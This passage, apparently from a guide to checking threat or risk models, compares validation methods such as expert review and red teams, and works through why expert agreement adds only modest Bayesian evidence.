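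| Changing the assumptions | None about attackers, though the decision may turn out to depend on a guess | Whether the true value lies outside the range tested |
| Asking independent experts | An expert supplies a fact that contradicts an assumption | Whether the experts share the same mistake |
| Using red teams | The team finds a workable attack that the model omits | Whether real attackers would choose as the team did |

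Agreement from experts or red teams usually adds only a little confidence in a model, because they might well agree with a wrong one too. Suppose experts would support a correct model 90% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. Their support then multiplies the odds that the model is right by only 1.5, while their disagreement divides the odds by four. Starting from even odds, a modeller would need eight independent, favourable checks like this to reach odds of 20 to 1. Three panels of experts who have read the same intelligence reports are not independent, so together they provide little more evidence than one panel.
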